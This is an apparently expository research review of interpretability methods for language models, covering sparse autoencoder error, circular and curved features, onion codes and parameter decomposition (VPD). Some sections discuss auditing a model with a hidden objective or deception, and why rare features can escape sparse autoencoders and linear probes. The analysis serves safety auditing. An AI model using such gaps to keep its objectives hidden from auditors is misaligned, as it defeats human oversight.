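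To make the match exact, researchers add an error node for whatever each transcoder misses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the model with error nodes behaves identically to the original only on the prompt for which researchers calculated the errors, because the errors would be different on another prompt. Error nodes are also starting points in the graph, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can see how much it influenced the answer but not what information it carried or where that information came from. To keep its graphs readable, the study includes only the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence.

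Measuring coverage can reveal the gap. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a *replacement score* as the fraction of influence from input to output that passes through features the researchers have grouped into concepts. If 60 units of influence pass through these features and 40 through error nodes, the score is 0.6. Each score applies to one graph, so a high score on a simple factual question is weak evidence of a high score on a different prompt.

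The errors themselves may also be informative. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses a classifier to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning, and the classifier's inputs include the influence of error nodes. This doesn't require anyone to know what the errors represent.

### A wrong assumption or a measured error

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists four possible explanations for imperfect reconstructions. Researchers may be bad at training SAEs, they may allow too few active units, part of the signal may be dense or hard to learn, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong.

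Those who want theory first can point to the last two. If activations did not consist entirely of sparse features along fixed directions, we would expect some error to remain even with larger dictionaries. Engels and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs may not be the only or best way to explain more of a model. But introduced error would also remain, and it is compatible with linear features. The same study found some support for the linear assumption, because a probe could predict the squared length of a whole activation almost perfectly, as it should if the activation is a sum of many nearly orthogonal features. The remainder is therefore stronger evidence against the completeness of current SAEs than against linearity.

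Researchers who rely on tests treat the remainder as an error to measure wherever it could affect a conclusion. If they intervene on the original model and a feature's predicted effect appears, their finding that the feature has this effect doesn't depend on how well the dictionary explains everything else. But to claim that nothing else has a comparable effect, they need the error to be small in the relevant cases, because the remainder could contain something that does.

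### A rare feature that matters for safety

Suppose a feature marks the situations in which a model would act on a hidden objective. It is active in one activation in a million, where it accounts for 5% of the variance. Its share of the total variance is then

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}.$$

An SAE with an FVU of 0.20 could miss four million features of this size. One with an FVU of 0.001, far better than any of the SAEs described here, could still miss 20,000. The average loss would not reveal the missing features either, because they occur too rarely to affect it much.

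The feature in this example could be an ordinary direction. The SAE missed it because learning it would hardly reduce the training loss, so a proof that all features are sparse and linear would not help an auditor find it. The auditor would need a theory of recovery that covers rare features, or a bound on what the unexplained part of an activation can do. An SAE would be even less likely to learn small features that need several dimensions. A comment on *what is the functional role of sae errors* points out that they use up several units for little improvement in reconstruction.

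Tracking the error prompt by prompt has a better chance of detecting a missing feature, since a feature with a tiny share of the variance can still have a large influence on one answer. A prompt on which error nodes carry 40% of the influence on the model's answer deserves investigation if they usually carry about 5%, but would look ordinary if their share normally ranges from 20% to 60%. The method also works only if someone applies it to a prompt that activates the feature.

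Researchers who know what kind of feature they are looking for can choose the training data accordingly. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for refusing requests in SAEs trained on conversations with a chat model, but not in SAEs trained on general text. In the example above, a dataset in which the dangerous feature is active in 1% of activations would raise its share of the variance 10,000-fold. But to build that dataset, researchers would already have to know which situations trigger the hidden objective.

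## Features that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of single directions, and some features may not have that form. Researchers often call all such features "nonlinear", but there are three different cases:

- A feature may need several dimensions and still lie in a flat subspace of activation space. Linear methods can find the subspace.
- A feature's values may lie along a curve or surface inside such a subspace. Linear methods still find the subspace, but a straight line between two values can pass through points that mean nothing.
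- It may be that no linear subspace isolates the feature, so linear methods miss it.

### The circle of weekdays

Any two numbers can be called a two-dimensional feature, so a search for multidimensional features needs a test for ones that don't break up into simpler features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind of split, and features for different dog breeds are an example of the second. A position on a unit circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other (their squares add up to 1) and both are nonzero almost everywhere.

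"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2. The researchers expected a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to spread many similar directions over such a feature. So they grouped the directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results for irreducibility. Out of 1,000 groups, days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. Each of these groups formed a circle with its members in calendar order. The same method found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether this is because few exist.

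To test whether models use their circles of days and months to calculate, experimenters gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 about days and 143 about months. The experimenters then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

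### Tuesday plus three days

A circle makes calendar arithmetic easy. Number the days from Monday = 0 and put day $k$ at the angle

$$\theta_k = \frac{360^\circ}{7}\,k.$$

Tuesday is then at 51.4°. Adding three days means rotating by 154.3°, which takes Tuesday to 205.7°, the position of Friday. The same rotation takes Saturday from 257.1° to 411.4°, which is the same angle as 51.4°, so the result is Tuesday, with no extra step needed to handle the end of the week.

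A single coordinate is not enough for this, because

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$

so the new first coordinate depends on both of the old ones. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62. Three days later, the first coordinate is −0.90 for Friday and −0.22 for Wednesday.

An SAE could represent Tuesday with two units along the axes, at strengths 0.62 and 0.78, for a total sparsity penalty of 1.40. A single unit that points at Tuesday has a penalty of 1, so training favours one unit per day. Each of these seven units is easy to interpret. But explaining the addition in terms of these units produces a list of 49 facts, such as "Tuesday and three give Friday", and leaves out the one rule that generates them all.

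In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by addition rather than rotation. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Rotation was a natural hypothesis because researchers had already found small networks that use circles to do modular arithmetic. Llama combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25.

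The main test was to copy part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never output a month. Calculations that came to 3 and to 15 led to different outputs, although both stand for March. The model's representations of numbers have circular components, with periods such as 5 and 10. The model therefore calculates with multi-dimensional features, but these represent numbers, not months.

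This is consistent with the earlier interventions. Moving the activation to another day's position changes one of the inputs to the calculation, regardless of how the model then adds. The interventions showed which information the model used, but not how it used it. A theory of learning would not have shown this either. Karkada and colleagues' derivation correctly predicts a loop of months from word counts, but it does not predict that a model will add in base 10.

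### The points between known values

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives text as tokens, not characters. They found that it represents this count along low-dimensional curved manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents).

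One advantage of a curve is that it can space values further apart than a straight line within the same bounds. If 100 counts are spaced evenly along a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbours are about 0.02 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are about 0.06 apart, and a curve that bends through more dimensions can be longer still.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention heads "twist" the curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. For example, if one axis gives the space left and the other gives the length of the next word, the model should break the line wherever the word is longer than the space, and the boundary is a straight line. The researchers confirmed their account with interventions and also found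 "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

If a feature lies on a curve, steering in a straight line may not work well. On the weekday circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each value and steered along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this moved the model's answer through the days in order, while straight-line steering made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Distances along the curve also correlated better with differences in the model's output than straight-line distances did (0.89 versus 0.53 for months, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages).

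A smooth curve through seven points doesn't show that the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do, since "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in several ways, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it:

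- **Steering.** Smooth movement around the circle had smooth effects when they steered at layer 28, near the output. At layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between.
- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by between one and two hours.
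- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" did not place the activation between the two days. It stayed near the line from the centre to one of them and moved inwards.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that the steps between states come partly from the model's scores for the names of the days, and that a continuous quantity, such as colour, might behave differently.

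Seven single directions might describe the weekdays fairly well, with distance from the centre of the circle as the strength. The interventions on the circle can't rule this out, because moving from Tuesday to Friday in the plane is the same as switching one direction off and another on. But seven directions in a plane can't all be nearly orthogonal: the cosine similarity is about 0.62 for neighbouring days and about −0.90 for days three apart. A defender of the original superposition hypothesis would have to give up near-orthogonality to keep one direction per feature.

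### Sparse autoencoders on curved features

An SAE can cover a curve with many units, each responding to a short stretch of it. Gurnee and colleagues found families of features that divide up the character count in this way, and compared them to place cells, the brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular place. But an SAE may use up its units on a few common curves and never learn rarer features.

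Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE devotes $n$ units to it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

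$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million units found just 3 million features.

They don't know whether real SAEs have this problem. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on artificial data spread over the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point had the same strength. When the strength also varied, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra units after about two per dimension. Engels and colleagues had seen such variation in the weekday circle. In a public SAE for a Gemma model, few directions were almost identical to their nearest neighbours, which suggests that the SAE was not covering curves very finely.

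A different design could remove the incentive to spread units over a curve. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, assumes that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions. It argues that the natural tool for such data is block-sparse, meaning that directions come in groups and each activation uses only a few groups. If the weekday plane were one group and the penalty depended on the length of the vector formed by its two strengths, every day would have a penalty of 1, and extra units would bring no benefit. This design rests on a richer assumption about activations, which still needs support from experiments or from a theory of learning.

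### Codes that no subspace isolates

The clearest example of the third case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update their activation at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored every position along the same directions, with a different magnitude for each position.

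A simplified version has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and stores a sequence as the sum of its tokens, with the first multiplied by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes (1.01, 0.1). The larger number is the first one, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. The researchers call these "onion" representations because reading them means peeling off one layer to get to the next.

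No linear readout can recover the second token directly. The first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when that token is A, and 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is B, so no threshold separates the two groups. The second coordinate adds no information, because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

The next table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the intended sequence. The first method swapped a linear subspace for each position, and the second swapped one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third changed a token at the scale used for its position.

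| Size of activation | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Change at the position's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The third method also works in the largest networks, which store positions in separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The failure of both linear methods in the small networks is better evidence. Probes designed to decode the whole sequence at once, including a nonlinear one, also failed in the small networks, while probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

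Nobody has shown that language models use such codes. An onion code is good for recalling a list in order but not for looking up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks use it because they lack room for a separate direction for every token in every position. Large language models might have a similar shortage, since they also have many more features than dimensions. A theory of learning could help if it predicted when this shortage leads to an onion code instead of ordinary superposition.

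Experiments discovered the code, as defenders of testing can point out. But the researchers kept looking after linear methods failed because the small networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly, which meant the tokens had to be stored somewhere. An auditor whose linear search for a hidden objective finds nothing may have no such reason to continue.

### When the wrong question makes a feature look nonlinear

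The Othello model at first seemed to be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to read the board accurately. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked when they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

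The colour of a piece depends on whether it is "mine" ($m = 1$) or "yours" ($m = -1$), and on whether black ($t = 1$) or white ($t = -1$) is about to move. The colour is $m \times t$, which is 1 for black, when the two signs agree, and $-1$ for white, when they differ. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ as separate coordinates, each of them is linearly readable, but no straight line separates the black cases from the white ones.

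The usual lesson from Othello is that a feature can look nonlinear because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. So a linear search can miss a feature even if the linear hypothesis is true. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. An auditor who probes for "deception" could make the same mistake if the model represents some related distinction instead.

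A defender of the hypothesis can always answer a counterexample by promising that a better description will turn up, but a new description that led to no successful predictions would only protect the hypothesis. In the Othello case, the new description passed a new test. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the represented board by adding vectors to the activation, and the network's moves changed accordingly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models trained on the game all learned the layout of the board.

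### What the wider hypothesis still forbids

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. None of the 2026 studies described here is a clear counterexample. The circles for weekdays and numbers lie in flat subspaces, and the line-breaking decision ends with a linear boundary. But as Csordás and colleagues point out, most tests for causal variables cover only linear encodings.

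*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models. Many researchers have responded to multi-dimensional features by allowing subspaces. The hypothesis is then, as Yao and colleagues put it, a family of hypotheses, and its members rule out different things:

| Version | Example it allows | What it forbids |
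|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal single directions | The Golden Gate Bridge direction | A plane that the model uses as a unit |
| Nearly orthogonal small subspaces | The weekday circle | Features that share directions and differ only in size, as in onion codes |
| Continuous curves in small subspaces | A character count along a curve | Stretches of the curve that have no intermediate meaning |

If a subspace may have as many dimensions as the activation itself, any activation fits the second version, so researchers have to limit the number in advance. With such a limit, Engels and colleagues argue that their version is stricter than the original. Any plane can be rewritten as two single directions, so activations that fit their version also fit the original, but theirs also requires each feature to be irreducible. In practice they measure irreducibility by degree, so applying the requirement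 takes some judgement. The third version is clearly testable, because Gupta and colleagues tested it on weekdays and got a negative result.

The simplified onion code also shows that features can be represented linearly even when a linear readout can't recover them, two claims that Garg and colleagues separate. The activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token in its position, so adding (0.1, −0.1) always changes a B in second place to an A. Someone could defend the linear representation hypothesis by limiting it to the first claim, but it would then no longer imply that the linear probes auditors rely on can recover the features.

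Multi-dimensional features are the least worrying of the three cases for an auditor who wants to show that something is absent, because a single direction still picks up part of them. One coordinate of the weekday circle doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but it separates both from Friday. A probe trained on a few values along a curve may fail on the values in between. Linear probes could entirely miss a feature stored like the second token of an onion code, however many concepts the auditor tried.

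## Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from a network's activations, so they depend on an assumption about what form features take in them. Another approach starts from the network's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Its supporters argue that activations contain much structure that the network never uses, and that researchers can't tell which structure it does use without looking at what the network computes.

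### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the points $(x, y)$ in all the available data lie on a complicated curve. The network processes the two numbers separately, and none of its computations depend on the curve. Its activations will still trace out a curve, because they are transformations of the data. An SAE trained on them may find units for short stretches of that curve. These units could be easy to interpret, but they would describe the data rather than the network's computation.

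The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong description. Suppose a network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with one unit for each kind of object needs one active unit per object, while an SAE with separate units for colours and shapes needs two. Training therefore favours the four combined units. The activations would look the same if the later layers did use the four combinations, so we can't tell from the activations alone which description is right. When many features occur together, the penalty can instead favour separate units. If three colours and three shapes are present in every combination, nine combined units are active but only six separate ones.

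In a third example, a layer approximates $x^2$ by adding up the outputs of ten neurons. The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the one that gives the sum. The activation also varies along other directions, and nothing makes an SAE favor the one the next layer reads. In this example, we can read that direction off the next weight matrix. In a large network, thousands of such computations may overlap in the same neurons, and finding the directions that matter is much harder.

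Supporters of this argument accept that it is not conclusive against activation-based methods. The examples show how these methods can go wrong, but not how often they do in language models. Interventions can catch some of the errors, since removing structure that a network doesn't use should leave its output unchanged. Someone who only wants to know that a network represents redness may also be satisfied with one unit for red squares and another for red circles. Supporters reply that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which contain all the same information in another arrangement.

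### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into a sum of parts of which each input needs only a few. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices, the simplest kind:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each part takes the dot product of the layer's input with $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that are in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the parts miss, and training keeps it small.

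A second network then estimates which parts each input needs. It takes the model's activations and gives every part a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the part has to stay. A value of 0 means that an experimenter should be able to remove the part, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. To test these estimates, the method multiplies each part by

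$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays in full, and a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant. The method runs the model with these altered weights and measures how far its predictions have moved, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

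No one can try every combination of values for $r_c$, so the method picks some at random and also searches for the ones that do the most damage. The search gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition, which its inventors abbreviate as VPD. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

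| Term | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | The most damaging ablations found change the model's predictions |
| Random | Random ablations change the model's predictions |
| Importance | Inputs need many parts |
| Frequency | The same part is needed on many inputs |
| $\Delta$ | The parts don't add up to the original weights |

The frequency term is meant to separate unrelated computations that happen to fit into one rank-one part. Suppose such a part is needed on eight tokens, four for each of two computations. Splitting it in two doesn't lower the importance term, because $4 + 4 = 8$. The frequency term adds $s \log_2(1 + s)$ for a part needed on $s$ tokens. This comes to 25.4 for the combined part and 18.6 for the two separate ones together, so training favours the split.

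### Why every combination of ablations matters

It would be simpler to remove all the unneeded parts at once and check that the output stays the same, but some false decompositions would pass. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input, and its only inputs are the three directions 120 degrees apart from the worked example of superposition. Two parts, one for each coordinate, describe this layer well. A false decomposition could instead have one part for each input, $w_1w_1^{\top}$, $w_2w_2^{\top}$ and $w_3w_3^{\top}$. Each part copies its own input perfectly, so each input appears to need only one part. The three parts add up to 1.5 times the original matrix, which makes $\Delta$ equal to $-0.5$ times the original. For the input $w_1 = (1, 0)$, the outputs are:

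| What stays on | Output |
|---|---|
| Part 1 | (1, 0) |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | (1.5, 0) |
| Part 1 and $\Delta$ | (0.5, 0) |
| Everything | (1, 0) |

The first and last rows are correct, so the simple check would accept this decomposition. VPD's check also requires the middle rows to be correct, so this decomposition fails. The decomposition into two coordinates passes because the second coordinate of this input is 0, so its part adds nothing at any strength. At the extreme, a false decomposition could have a separate part for every training example, like a lookup table, and reveal nothing about how the network handles new inputs.

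The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's behaviour on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still explain its behaviour on both. Researchers need a property like this to build an account of a whole model from individual cases.

However, the requirement is too strict if taken literally. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each shift some output, half of them by $+0.01$ and half by $-0.01$. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the negative ones raises it by 5. So when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same values of $r_c$ for every input in a batch. The search then has to find faults that recur across inputs and can't exploit noise specific to one input. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough.

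### From attribution to adversarial search

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that this isn't enough to find a network's mechanisms, because it can't identify mechanisms in superposition and it works on one layer at a time, although a mechanism may span several.

That paper introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the first method in this line. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the method as learning components that add up to the whole network and keeping only those with the highest attributions, which are estimates of how much each component affects the output. Each component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. The method was also very sensitive to its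 settings.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more robust and reduced the compute it needs. It uses rank-one parts, so each part of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. It also replaces the attributions with learned causal importances, which are tested with random ablations. The new method was better at finding the known mechanisms in toy models, and it avoided a tendency for the learned weights to shrink.

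Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model without the adversarial term, a search could find ablations that harmed the model's predictions more than random ablations did. VPD added the adversarial and frequency terms, and with them the method could decompose a small but complete language model.

### How well the parts reproduce a small language model

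The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 had any noticeable importance. On average, the model needed 205 parts per token, or about 2% of those 10,000.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts left on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation the model had used when it reached the same performance.

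| Parts left on (without $\Delta$) | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The selected parts therefore lose a good deal of the model's ability. The result is similar to the 10% that Gao's team reported for their SAE on GPT-4, although that SAE replaced a single layer and VPD replaced nearly the whole model. The comparison is only rough because the two models are so different.

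Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, at once. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with at least 0.32 for VPD.

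The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations at every layer. When they received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings, and also when the experimenters replaced one layer at a time. This stability is better evidence for VPD than its original lead over transcoders, because a transcoder that does well only when its neighbours make particular errors has learned to compensate for those errors and doesn't faithfully describe its own layer.

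VPD did much worse when the search for damaging ablations ran for more steps. After 20 steps, the altered model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, but they think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

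### Interpretability and agreement between runs

To test whether the parts are interpretable, the team gave a language model several pieces of text on which a part was important, plus one "intruder" on which it was not, and asked it to find the intruder. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output. But a good score doesn't establish that the decomposed model computes with these parts, as Heap and colleagues showed for SAEs using random networks. Some parts had mixed roles. One was important for female names and text about women, but also in scientific contexts.

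Larger transcoder dictionaries contained more active units, as expected from feature splitting. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether it had half, twice or four times the usual number available. This is good evidence that giving VPD more capacity doesn't make its parts narrower. In a second test, 57% of the units in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This test is less convincing, because VPD's parts often have no close match in another run.

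VPD found quite different parts when run with different random seeds. For each part in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar part in another run and averaged the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. VPD scored 0.48 for the directions its parts write to and 0.52 for those they read from. Before training, its parts scored 0.13. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 if each unit wrote to one layer and 0.61 if it could write to several. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively, so the training objective may explain much of the difference between VPD and ordinary transcoders.

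Working with weights therefore hasn't solved the identifiability problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. That priority is reasonable for explaining how a model produces a particular answer, but claims that a mechanism is absent face the same difficulty as they do with unstable SAE units.

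### Attention that spans several heads

Researchers have usually studied attention one head at a time, although several heads may share a computation. VPD splits the matrices for a whole attention layer, so a single part can span all the heads.

A head decides how much one position should attend to an earlier one by comparing a *query* from the first with a *key* from the second. Each comes from multiplying an activation by a weight matrix. If $h$ and $h'$ are the two activations, and VPD has split both matrices into parts, the attention score is a sum over pairs of parts (leaving out an adjustment for distance and any remainder $\Delta$):

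$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot h)\,(u_c \cdot u'_{c'})\,(v'_{c'} \cdot h').$$

This lets researchers ask which pair is responsible for a pattern of attention. In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part favoured recent tokens. Both were important on nearly every token and had weights in several heads. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while ablating other query parts had almost no effect.

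Another pair responded to phrases such as "it is". The query part activated strongly on most forms of "to be", including the "is" in "she is", but it was usually important only after a word such as "it" or "there". The pair sometimes mistakenly linked a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A circuit of six parts

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for small sets of parts that would produce this prediction. One search removed all the other parts, while the second also required the prediction to hold under damaging ablations.

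| Size of the set | Probability of "her" with the set alone | Probability with damaging ablations of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six parts carry information about gender forward from "princess", and others respond to the verb "lost". This neat explanation passes several ordinary tests. Ablating one of the parts changes the full model's top prediction to "his", and the six parts alone also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they leave out most of the computation, including the parts that suppress other possible predictions. They give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which should itself make researchers suspicious.

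Defenders of causal testing can accept this result, because a more demanding causal test exposed the gap without any theory of learning. The easier tests support only the claim that the six parts contribute to the prediction. The inventors of VPD think the same problem casts doubt on many circuits that other researchers have found by searching for small sufficient sets.

### Editing one part by hand

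If a part has a clear role, changing its weights should have a predictable effect. The team chose a part that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would follow that character with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also had some effects on other text.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. After training on 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects near the emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the task as cherry-picked, since the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit confirmed a prediction about one part, but it doesn't yet show that decomposing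 a model is a better way to change it.

### Which assumptions remain

VPD doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features along fixed directions. Its parts read and write along directions because that is how matrices work, whatever the activations represent. VPD also allows for computations that need several dimensions. For example, rotating a point around a circle of weekdays would take at least two rank-one parts, which researchers could group. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping parts that are important at the same token, though they rarely needed it for their analyses. The method misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions.

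A transcoder replaces part of a model with a different kind of network, which may be able to compute things the original can't. By contrast, every combination of VPD's parts is a possible setting of the original model's weights, so researchers have to guess less in advance about the form of the computation.

They still have to assume that the network is *modular*, meaning it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If it did, ablation couldn't separate them. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reply acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. This could affect basic operations that language models need constantly, such as attention to the previous token.

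VPD's loss also favours decompositions with few active parts per input. Finding few active parts is therefore only weak evidence that the model works this way, just as a low L0 is for an SAE. The results offer some support, because the model kept part of its ability with about 2% of the parts. If it had used all its weights together on every token, such a small selection should have done much worse. But the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, and the longer adversarial searches showed that many of the omitted parts could matter.

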